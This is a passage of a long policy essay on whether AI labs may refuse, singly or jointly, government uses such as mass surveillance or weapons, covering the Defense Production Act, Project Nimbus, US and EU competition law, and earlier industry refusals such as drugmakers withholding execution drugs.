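### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Unlike payments, threats and careful wording, the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, can take the decision away from the lab. Title I of the act lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before other orders. Wilfully disobeying is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

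Presidents have used this law to end refusals. In January 2001, several natural gas suppliers wanted to stop selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility close to bankruptcy, because they doubted it could pay. President Clinton, relying partly on the Act, ordered them to keep delivering, and President Bush extended the order into February. The suppliers' reasons were financial rather than ethical, but the power doesn't depend on why a company refuses.

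It is less clear that an order could remove restrictions from an AI model. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two bans were regularly established terms. The Pentagon could have replied that the product was Claude and the bans were conditions attached to it. Hegseth threatened to use the Act but never did, so no court had to decide the question. If the refusal were trained into the model instead of written in a contract, the government would have a harder case, because it would be ordering the lab to build something new.

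If the ministry orders a lab to supply its model, the lab has not betrayed its rivals as it would by selling voluntarily. The rivals therefore have no reason to retaliate, and the lab's customers would probably forgive it. The labs' understanding might survive even though the ministry would be using the model to read everyone's messages. A lab that wanted the contract but feared the backlash could even ask privately for an order and then protest against it in public.

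### Contracts that the supplier can't leave

The Israeli government guarded against refusal in advance when it hired Google and Amazon in 2021 to provide cloud computing and AI services under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract. According to Communications Today's *International Circuit*, Zviel Ganz, a lawyer at the Finance Ministry, told journalists that the tender's requirements prevented the companies from shutting the service down, and the contracts also barred them from denying service to particular government bodies. Some Google employees were asking at the time for a review of the company's contracts with institutions such as the Israeli military, but under those terms a review could not have ended the service.

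Leaked documents revealed more of the contract in October 2025. According to *‘No Restrictions’ and a Secret ‘Wink’* (Abraham, 2025), Google and Amazon had agreed to disregard their own terms of service and to tell Israel if a foreign court demanded its data. If the court forbade them to tell Israel, they would send a coded payment instead. The sum began with the dialling code of the country concerned, so 1,000 shekels meant the United States and 3,900 meant Italy (*No Restrictions and a Secret Wink*, The Wire's reprint of the article). Both companies denied evading their legal obligations.

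Google couldn't see much of what Israel did with Google's cloud services. Asser Institute's *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* quotes a lawyer who thought Google was admitting that it could not regularly check for harm to human rights. The lawyer compared this to a blank cheque for the Israeli military.

Microsoft, which also sold cloud services to the Israeli military, was free to withdraw. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Much of the archive was in the Netherlands. Microsoft ordered a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had disabled some storage and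 AI services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry. Smith said Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data.

By then, the Guardian reported, Unit 8200 had already moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre, within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. If it did, the recordings went to a company that had already promised, under Nimbus, not to cut off Israeli government bodies.

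Microsoft took about seven weeks to reach its decision, while a customer with another supplier available needed only a few days to switch. Microsoft stopped supplying a use that broke its terms, which is more than most suppliers have done, but it probably didn't stop the surveillance. A joint refusal by Microsoft and Amazon would have been a much bigger obstacle, but the Nimbus terms made a joint refusal nearly impossible.

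Terms like these also affect which companies get the work. The Guardian reported that Microsoft had bid for Nimbus too, and that its bid suffered because it would not accept some of Israel's demands. When a buyer insists on a supplier that can't leave, the companies most likely to refuse later drop out at the start. EFF, a digital rights group, has since urged Google and Amazon to publish an independent assessment of Nimbus's effect on human rights. They could do that, but the reported terms would stop them from withdrawing the service if the assessment found harm.

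### The case for the state

A government can't know in advance which uses a lab will object to, and some of them will be uses that most voters want. That is an argument for these tactics, even if they are easy to dislike when the use is reading private messages.

The government's argument starts with accountability for the use of force. Elected officials decide when to use weapons and collect intelligence, legislatures and courts set limits, and voters can remove officials who abuse the power. A lab that forbids a lawful use replaces their judgement with its own, though nobody elected its head and it answers only to its owners and customers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes that the terms of war belong to those "most accountable to the American people", not to companies seeking a profit. AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, filed the only brief that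 supported the government in the D.C. Circuit. Thayer adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical tool creates a danger in the field even if it never intends sabotage.

This argument is much stronger against a joint refusal than against Anthropic's alone. If one lab declines, the government buys from another and its authority is unaffected, but if every capable lab declines together, private companies have in effect prohibited a policy that the law allows. A successful joint refusal would be much closer to the veto that Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking. People who would welcome a joint refusal to supply mass surveillance might not accept a joint refusal to supply air defence.

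### Whether lawful means accountable

The argument assumes that the public's representatives have approved any lawful use, but they often haven't considered the uses that new technology makes possible. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, notes that the main American rule on autonomous weapons, which requires rigorous testing before deployment, is an internal Pentagon policy, not a statute. Anthropic made a similar point about surveillance during its negotiations, writing that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". If Congress has never considered whether a machine may assemble a profile of every American from purchased records, an official who orders this isn't carrying out the voters' decision.

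Duffy argues that Congress should set the limits on AI in war or surveillance, rather than a company's terms of service or an agreement between officials and executives. Four senior senators wrote to both sides in February, but only to ask them to keep negotiating. A lab can defend a refusal more easily if it says it will accept whatever Congress decides after a proper debate, because the refusal then gives Congress time to vote. That defence wouldn't help Anthropic on weapons if its objection is that the technology is unreliable, since a vote wouldn't make a model more accurate.

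Elections also make a government accountable only to people who can vote in them. Most of the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded cannot vote in Israeli elections. Rosen observes that neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's forbid mass surveillance of foreigners, so on this point the labs' red lines protect much the same people as elections do.

### Whether a seller may decline

Thayer concedes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems and then keeps a say over lawful operations. That narrows the disagreement a good deal, because Anthropic's bans were there from the start, and the Pentagon had accepted them but later wanted to change the terms.

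Since 1994, as the trade associations told the court, Congress has required agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable, generally on ordinary commercial terms. If the authority of elected lawmakers is what matters, it partly supports a seller's standard terms. But the law also allows clauses that carry out other laws or executive orders, and in 1994 Congress was hardly thinking of software that picks targets.

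### Whether a restriction is a kill switch

The Microsoft case shows that a vendor can cut off a military customer. But Microsoft ran the service on its own machines, whereas Anthropic had no access to the copy of Claude that the Pentagon used. A government worried about being cut off should care mostly about who runs the system.

The any-lawful-use clause doesn't help much with sabotage either. The government feared a secretly altered model whatever the contract said, and Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have saved Anthropic. A supplier willing to poison its software would also sign a clause promising not to. Testing each model, keeping a working copy and having a second supplier would protect better against sabotage.

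The government's remaining argument is that a model might stop unexpectedly because of how its maker trained it. This is a reasonable worry, and the D.C. Circuit relied on it when it ruled for the Pentagon. But the majority's reading of the statute is broader than this worry. According to CCIA, the majority took "manipulate" to mean roughly to arrange or control skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to allow, with no bad motive required. Judge Henderson objected in dissent that, on this reading, any contractor able to enforce limits the department finds unreasonable is certain to be a risk. Applied consistently, this reading would make OpenAI a greater risk than Anthropic, because OpenAI kept more technical control.

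### Whether punishment silences people

The two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, but the exclusion can discourage others from speaking out whatever the motive. In a brief to the California court, 38 people working in AI warned that the penalties would discourage professional debate about how the technology can go wrong. This should worry anyone who accepts the state's argument, because voters can hold officials to account only for what they know about, and a supplier that fears punishment is less likely to tell them.

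A government still has to be able to drop a supplier it doesn't trust, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own AI vendors. Accountability for the use of force is a good reason to let the Pentagon buy elsewhere, but a poor reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated work, as Hegseth tried to do. Such a ban doesn't return any military decision to people whom voters can remove.

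## What competition law allows

American law treats two labs that agree to turn away the same contract as competitors who have agreed not to sell. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", and courts apply it to unwritten understandings too. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to $100 million and its executives up to ten years in prison, though prosecutors mostly keep criminal charges for price-fixing and similar cartels. Anyone the agreement injures can sue for three times the loss. The federal government can do so too when it is the customer, so the Pentagon could sue labs that jointly refused it.

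### What counts as an agreement

A lab that decides alone to refuse a use of its models is fairly safe under US antitrust law. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer may choose its customers and announce in advance whom it will refuse, so long as it isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly. Anthropic's red lines are this kind of refusal.

Companies can make an unlawful agreement without meeting or signing anything. In 1934 the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named them all as recipients. He asked each to forbid cheap tickets and double features at later showings of its films, and the distributors adopted the main restrictions. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) the Supreme Court found an unlawful conspiracy, even though there was no evidence that the distributors had spoken to one another. Each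 knew that the others had received the same invitation and that the plan needed all of them.

Conditional promises carry the same legal risk. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded the big toy makers to stop selling their ordinary lines to discount warehouse clubs. No maker was willing to lose the clubs' business alone, so each wanted to know that its rivals would do the same. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that this was a boycott among the toy makers, with the retailer as go-between. If Alder tells Birch that it will refuse the interior ministry for as long as Birch does, and Birch agrees, a judge would probably treat their arrangement much like the toy makers'.

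Identical behaviour alone isn't enough to show an illegal agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), consumers sued the regional telephone companies because none had tried to sell service in another's territory. They quoted one chief executive as saying that doing so might earn a quick dollar but "that doesn't make it right". The Supreme Court threw the case out. Each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory, so the complaint needed facts that made an agreement plausible, not merely possible.

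Judges therefore look for conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. In the high-cost version of the four-lab example, no lab wants to be the only signer, so a court has no reason to infer a promise from their refusals. In the low-cost version, signing is always more profitable, so a plaintiff would argue that a lab interested only in profit would refuse only if it had an understanding with its rivals. The lab can reply that it refused on principle. Anthropic could support that reply with a long record, but a lab that had been bidding for the same work a month earlier would struggle to do so.

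So the law tolerates a refusal that needs no promise and suspects one that does.

### Boycotts that courts condemn outright

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning that they consider no justification for them. They judge the rest under the rule of reason, which first requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then show that it benefits competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

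Courts have condemned some group boycotts without considering whether they were reasonable, and have weighed the reasonableness of others. The Fashion Originators' Guild was an association of dress designers and manufacturers whose members refused to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs. It sent shoppers into stores to look for copies and distributed cards naming the retailers who cooperated and those who didn't. Its members sold more than 60% of the country's higher-priced dresses. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld an order against the guild and said that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, had not needed to hear evidence that the boycott was reasonable. The Court added that private companies could not combine to punish copying even if it were unlawful.

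Each lab can already cut off a customer that copies its model, for its own reasons and on its own evidence. If the labs kept a common list and all closed the same accounts, the list would look much like the red cards in that case.

The Court later narrowed the rule. Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops, expelled one member without a hearing. In 1985 the Court held that the expulsion was illegal per se only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something its rivals needed to compete. A year later the Court declined to apply the per se rule to a group of Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send patients' X-rays to insurers. It said the rule was mainly for firms with market power that boycott suppliers or customers to keep them from dealing with a competitor. The dentists still lost, because they had no justification that concerned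 competition.

A joint refusal to supply models for surveillance resembles the dentists' refusal more than the dressmakers', because the labs would be withholding a service from a buyer, not driving out a rival. But an agreement not to supply something limits output, and courts normally condemn such limits per se. Felstead thinks a court could treat a joint pause in AI development that way (*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). Refusing one use limits output much less than a pause does, so the labs have a reasonable argument for the rule of reason, though no court has decided the point.

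The cooperative's case also bears on Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model. *Colgate* protects decisions like Anthropic's own choice of recipients. The legal position would change if competing recipients helped decide who else got in, because a security firm left out could argue that those recipients controlled something it needed.

### Public safety as a defence

Labs would naturally defend a joint refusal by saying that the use is dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to compete on price. They could discuss fees only after a client had chosen them, and had to withdraw if the client insisted on comparing prices first. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless designs for bridges and buildings, which could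 kill people.

The Court did not ask whether this was true, because it held that the rule of reason covers only an agreement's effect on competition. In its view, Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, including for public safety. The Court called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Anyone who believes that competition is too dangerous in a particular industry has to persuade Congress.

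The lower court had forbidden the society to publish any official opinion that competitive bidding was unethical, and the Supreme Court upheld most of that order despite a free-speech objection. If a court found that labs had enforced a red line through a trade association, it might similarly forbid the association to call the use unethical, though each lab could still say so itself.

Unlike the engineers' rule, a red line on surveillance would not suppress price competition. Felstead adds that the risks of advanced AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction, so a court might be more lenient with the labs. There is some precedent for this. The Ivy League universities and MIT had agreed not to outbid one another with financial aid, and in 1993 a federal appeals court ordered a full hearing of their argument that the agreement opened places to poorer students. But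 in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the body that runs American college sport and repeated that social justifications do not make a restraint of trade lawful, so it would be risky for a lab to rely on the 1993 case.

### Sellers who refused a government

The closest precedent for labs jointly refusing the Pentagon is a boycott by lawyers in Washington, D.C. In the early 1980s the city paid private lawyers to defend people too poor to hire their own, at $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it, rates set in 1970. About 100 lawyers did most of this work and depended on it for nearly all their income. In August 1983 they resolved to take no new cases after 6 September unless the city raised their fees, and nearly all of them kept to it. Within ten days the officials who ran the criminal courts thought the system was close to collapse, and the city agreed to pay $35 an hour.

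The FTC then brought a case against the lawyers. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low and that the boycott had improved the defence of poor people. It still held the boycott illegal per se because it was an agreement among competitors about price and output. The lawyers had argued that the boycott carried a political message and that they had too little power to harm anyone. Justice Stevens wrote that the rule applies even to boycotts that do no harm, just as laws against speeding and stunt flying apply to skilful drivers and pilots.

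Justice Blackmun argued that the city could have broken the boycott because it was the only buyer and could have required other members of the bar to take the cases. A government buyer of AI has similar advantages, including its other suppliers and the Defense Production Act. But Blackmun was in the minority, so a buyer's power to break a boycott is no defence for the sellers who join one.

### A refusal that asks for no money

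The lawyers wanted a raise, and the Court relied heavily on that to distinguish their case from *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). In 1966, Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, stopped buying from white merchants to demand desegregated schools, Black police officers and ordinary courtesy. A state court ordered the boycotters to pay the merchants about $1.25 million. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects a peaceful boycott meant to bring about political change. In the lawyers' case, the Court explained that the Port Gibson boycotters had sought no special advantage for themselves.

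Labs that refuse to help read citizens' messages aren't asking for a raise either, and they lose a contract by refusing. This is their best argument, but it has weaknesses. The residents of Port Gibson were customers who didn't compete with one another to sell anything. Labs do compete, and each gains from the others' promises, because a rival that has promised to refuse can't take its business. The labs might also want to keep the customer, but on better terms, as Anthropic did. A joint demand that the Pentagon accept two exceptions or lose every supplier looks more like the lawyers' demand than like a protest.

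Another 1982 case is also discouraging. American dockworkers refused to unload Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan, though they wanted nothing for themselves. The Supreme Court held that this broke labour law and that the First Amendment did not protect it, because the refusal was meant to coerce and not just to communicate. Labour law has its own rules on boycotts, so the decision doesn't settle the question for labs, but it shows that a political motive won't always protect people who withhold a service together.

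Labs have much more freedom to ask for a law. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, competitors may lobby the government together even if they hope to hurt a rival. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could jointly ask Congress to ban the mass surveillance of Americans, file a joint comment on a draft contract clause, or pay for advertisements. The Court refused to extend this protection to the Washington lawyers, because the harm came from their boycott and not from the law they were asking for. So labs may not agree to stop selling until they get a ban.

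### Buist v. Anthropic

A pending lawsuit may show how courts treat labs that coordinate in public. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow AI development together, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in the federal court in San Francisco, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, which would leave subscribers with less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies lobbying for regulation or an exemption.

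The complaint, quoted in Stan's (2026) *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It contains no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance, and they also cite the July petition by AI company employees.

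The plaintiffs emphasize what the companies said about the law. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. In their complaint, the plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

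The request for a waiver is weak evidence of an agreement, since careful companies ask about the law before they act. Lehane's confirmation is stronger, because it shows that competitors were talking privately while their leaders endorsed a common aim. But they may have been discussing tests and security, and an executive who agrees that the industry should slow down hasn't promised to delay any particular model. The subscribers must also show a loss, which is hard within a week of the alleged agreement. As of early December no ruling had been reported. The companies' natural next step is to ask the judge to dismiss the case under *Twombly*.

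A shared red line would leave similar evidence. When Altman endorsed Anthropic's red lines in February, the word "independently" helped guard against a charge of collusion. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon hours later helped more, because it is hard to accuse a lab that signs of conspiring to refuse. If OpenAI had refused to sign, a plaintiff could have argued that Amodei's statement and Altman's were an offer and an acceptance.

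In such a case, a ministry would not have the subscribers' difficulty in showing losses. If it paid more for a worse system or went without, it could cite the contract it failed to get.

A lab that wants its rivals to trust its refusal has to make it public, clear and conditional on their refusing too, and each of those features helps a plaintiff. Private assurances would be harder to find but would look much worse once found. The FTC has also acted against one-sided invitations to coordinate, without requiring that anyone accept them. In 2006 it obtained an order against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose executives had used a call with investors to signal how a rival could help end a price war.

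### The request for an exemption

Amodei described the waiver he wanted as narrow, and it would not require the government to join the talks. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies went further when they approached Congress and regulators, seeking a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. According to the headline, the administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to make the market hard for newcomers to enter.

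Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had made the same accusation in September. He said the companies were asking both for regulations that would protect them from challengers and for permission to cooperate, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of the combination. He was speaking for himself and did not name Anthropic, according to Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would grant such an exemption to the most powerful companies in history.

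This suspicion makes more sense for a slowdown than for a refused use. A slowdown could save every lab a lot of money on computing and keep smaller rivals from catching up while rules are set in the leaders' favor. Turning down a surveillance contract only loses money. But an exemption broad enough to cover ethical refusals would also let a few companies decide together which lawful customers may have advanced AI, and that power would be useful to them for other purposes.

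Some members of Congress were already working on something narrower. Senators had secured a limited exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. In July Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information about listed security risks and, if they first notified the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, agree to delay or limit the release, deployment or use of AI to reduce those risks. An earlier House version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), covered only exchanges of information and assistance for coordinating such limits, and also required notice to the FTC.

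The Senate text would probably not protect the red lines in the Pentagon dispute. Its list of risks includes biological and cyber weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over an AI system, and theft or weaponisation by a hostile country such as China. It doesn't mention mass surveillance or autonomous weapons in American hands. Because the list covers AI that escapes its developer's oversight, a lab might argue that an any-lawful-use clause creates a listed risk by reducing the lab's ability to oversee its own model. That argument is weak, because the paragraph covers what the AI does, not what a customer negotiates. The labs would also have to prove that reducing a listed risk was their only substantial purpose.

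*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), a release from Senator Jim Banks's office, says the bill explicitly prohibits boycotts. In the bill's text, however, that prohibition applies to sharing information, not to agreements that limit use. Labs could therefore agree, after giving notice, to withhold a model from a Chinese military laboratory, but they would have no protection if they withheld it from an American agency that wanted to watch Americans.

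Its supporters seem content with that. They include Google and the America First Policy Institute, which backed the Pentagon against Anthropic in court. Gail Slater of the think tank American Compass also endorsed it. She previously ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, where she saw no exemption for AI firms on national security grounds, according to MLex's *US DOJ's Slater sees no antitrust exemption for AI firms*.

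The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts about this in November, and the most common answer was that the agencies should give guidance but that there should be no new legal exemption. Several thought courts could already use the rule of reason to distinguish genuine safety work from a cartel. One disagreed, because *Professional Engineers* arguably bars courts from weighing safety against competition at all. Another warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that shut rivals out.

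The experts who trust the rule of reason are probably right about shared testing and incident reports. Testing a model together can improve the product, and a court may count that benefit. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks the labs have more room in these areas than the argument over a waiver suggests. But the doubter is right about refusals, because the main benefit of refusing a surveillance contract goes to people who never buy anything from the labs, and a court may not count it.

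### Asking the refused customer for permission

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests using these letters for safety work, along with new guidelines to replace those that the department and the FTC withdrew in December 2024. A favourable letter would reassure a company's board, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*.

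The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth considered using against Anthropic, offers fuller protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors when national defence requires them, and it gives companies that follow an approved plan a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no alternative less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. In 2020 the government used this power to let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries during the pandemic.

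Both routes go through the executive branch. The government is a regulator or an ally when labs agree on a slowdown or a joint defence against Chinese copying, but it is the customer when they refuse the Pentagon. Labs would have to ask the attorney general to approve an agreement against another department of the same administration, or ask the president to declare that national defence requires companies to refuse the military. The Justice Department seems unlikely to issue a letter, even reluctantly. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that the acting head of the antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said in April that he wanted America to be a giant in AI without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" rules.

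Congress has less of a conflict of interest than the Pentagon, because it isn't the buyer and can overrule the Pentagon. If Congress required the labs to refuse a use, their compliance would not be an antitrust conspiracy.

Standards bodies don't need permission to write technical standards. Since 2004, federal law has required courts to judge this work under the rule of reason, and bodies that notify the government are protected from triple damages. A standards body could define mass surveillance, or specify how to test whether a person really controls a weapon. That would help labs that mean different things by the same red line, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Each lab could then decide for itself whether to put the definition in its contracts.

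The protection ends when members use the body to shut something out. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring learned that a fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipe. They paid for 230 new members to attend its annual meeting, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that their campaign was not protected lobbying, even though many local governments routinely adopted the association's code as law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also treats joint research more leniently, but Felstead notes that it excludes agreements to restrict output.

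### European and Dutch law

European law finds agreements more easily than American law does, but also exempts them more readily. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile-phone companies, the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors can be enough to establish a concerted practice. The same article exempts an agreement that improves production or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it needs to, and leaves real competition in place. Dutch law contains the same prohibition and exemption.

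The Dutch competition authority tested an ethical agreement against these rules in the "Chicken of Tomorrow" case. Supermarkets, farmers and poultry processors had agreed to stop selling the cheapest factory-farmed chicken by 2020 and replace it with birds that had slightly better lives. The authority surveyed shoppers and calculated that they were willing to pay about €0.82 more per kilo for the improvements, which would cost them about €1.46. In 2015 it concluded that the agreement broke the law because consumers would lose more than they gained.

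The supermarkets later improved their chicken separately, under pressure from animal-welfare campaigners. When the authority looked again in 2020, it found that the ordinary chicken on sale met higher welfare standards than the agreement would have required. That is encouraging for parallel refusals, although a refusal to supply surveillance, unlike an improvement in chicken welfare, fails if even one company doesn't take part.

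The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more permissive. Their sustainability goals include respect for human rights, and under them an agreement to obey a precise ban in a binding treaty, such as one on child labour, raises no competition problem. They also allow common standards that companies join freely and can exceed, if the members together have no more than 20% of the market or the standard doesn't significantly raise prices or lower quality.

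A red line on surveillance fits these rules badly. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, and the treaties that protect privacy are too general to count as precise bans. The leading labs have far more than 20% of the market for the most capable models. The guidelines also require the people who benefit to overlap substantially with the consumers in the market, but here the consumer is the ministry and the people who benefit are the citizens it wants to watch. A lawyer could reply that a ministry buys on its citizens' behalf, though that argument is stronger in a democracy.

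European judges have sometimes accepted ethics in its own right as a reason for restricting competition. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice let the Dutch bar forbid its members to form partnerships with accountants because the rule protected lawyers' independence. A similar argument failed for the American engineers. In December 2023, however, the Court of Justice ruled in the case on football's breakaway Super League that the *Wouters* approach can't save an agreement whose object is to restrict competition. Plaintiffs would argue that a joint refusal to sell is such an agreement.

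### The tools the law removes

The law takes most of a cartel's tools away from labs and leaves each lab with weaker versions that it can use alone.

| Tool | Legal problem if labs use it together | What a lab can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Common wording for a refusal | The text is direct evidence of an agreement | Publish its own terms, using a public definition |
| Exchange of contract details | Shows an agreement, and may be illegal in itself | Read what rivals and buyers publish |
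| A shared auditor | The auditor becomes the go-between, as Toys "R" Us did | Hire its own auditor and publish the findings |
| Payments from a member that defects | Courts would see the discipline of a cartel | Nothing comparable |
| Expulsion from shared security work | A group boycott, especially if outsiders need the work to compete | End its own dealings with the defector for its own reasons |
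| A promise to refuse if others do | An exchange of promises | Announce a policy, and revise it later |

Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which labs test their models for dangerous abilities and pause together when one model fails. Each lab could contract separately with the same auditor instead of with its rivals. That would be easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. Commitments, notification, verification and penalties would make the scheme hold, but they would also prove to a court that an agreement exists. In Europe the auditor could be liable too. In 2015 the Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand for helping to run cartels in a market where it sold nothing. AC-Treuhand was the successor to Fides, the Swiss firm that once compiled sales figures for cartels.

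The law also gives labs another way to leave the agreement. The first member to report a criminal cartel to the Justice Department can escape prosecution and pay reduced damages. This programme may not cover a refusal on ethical grounds, but a nervous lab could still settle early and offer to testify against the others. It would be giving that evidence to the customer the labs had agreed to refuse, and it could sign a contract with that customer the same week.

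## What earlier industry refusals achieved

Companies in other industries have refused customers or uses for decades, mostly without the penalties, shared auditors and exchanged promises that competition law makes risky for labs. The cases differ in who joined, who stayed out, what companies lost by refusing, how anyone noticed a breach and how the state responded. These differences partly explain what happened to the refused use.

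### Drugs for executions

American states that execute prisoners by lethal injection long used three hospital drugs: an anaesthetic, a paralytic and potassium chloride, which stops the heart. Refusing to supply them cost the drug companies almost nothing, because a state that executes a few people a year buys only a few vials, and the maker risks having its name attached to a killing. The companies withdrew one at a time, mostly under pressure from campaigners. Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped producing it in 2011. By the time Pfizer blocked sales for executions in May 2016, all 25 approved makers of potential execution drugs had declared their opposition, according to *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (Dyer, 2016). This parallel refusal covered every approved supplier, which no refusal by AI labs has come close to doing.

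The states looked for other sources of drugs. KFF Health News' *States Try to Obscure Execution Details as Drugmakers Hinder Lethal Injection* describes federal agents seizing an illegally imported sedative in 2011 and Idaho officials travelling by private plane to look for drugs. According to The Intercept (2023), Arkansas obtained a banned drug by deceiving its distributor, McKesson, which sued. McKesson later said it would not sell drugs for lethal injection, but its statement did not mention equipment, and it kept selling catheters to Oklahoma's prisons.

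Most of the 32 states that then had the death penalty also made their suppliers' names secret. Officials said that opponents of the death penalty might attack suppliers, while critics thought the real aim was to stop manufacturers from finding out where their drugs went (Connecticut Public, 2016). Secrecy did stop manufacturers from finding out, as Robert Dunham of the Death Penalty Information Center, a research group, told The Intercept (2016). The drug makers were in much the same position as labs trying to learn what a rival has agreed to in a classified contract.

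Secrecy also protects small pharmacies that mix drugs to order, and these pharmacies can charge high prices. In October 2026 Indiana paid $275,000 for six vials of pentobarbital, a sedative. Lawyers for Jeffrey Weisheit, whom the state executed on 5 November, said a hospital would have paid $9,000 (Rahman, 2026, *Indiana executes murderer with drug linked to pharmacy facing state probe*). The lawyers used a poorly redacted invoice to identify the seller as a pharmacy that state regulators were threatening to close, though Indiana has not confirmed the name. If the lawyers are right, the refusal raised the price about thirtyfold, and the money went to a seller with little reputation to lose.

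Tennessee has also spent heavily on execution drugs, nearly $1.2 million since January 2023, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Newly Obtained Records Reveal Tennessee Spent $1.2 Million for Lethal Injection Drugs* (2026). The state paused executions in 2022 and announced at the end of 2024 that it would switch to pentobarbital alone (Law360's *Executions Rose In 2024 As Death Penalty Support Wanes*). In September 2026 a prisoner, Christa Pike, survived two doses. The governor ordered an outside review, but the state is trying to stop Pike's lawyers from examining the drug because that would reveal the supplier (CBS News' *Tennessee moves to prevent Christa Pike's attorneys from examining drug* (2026)).

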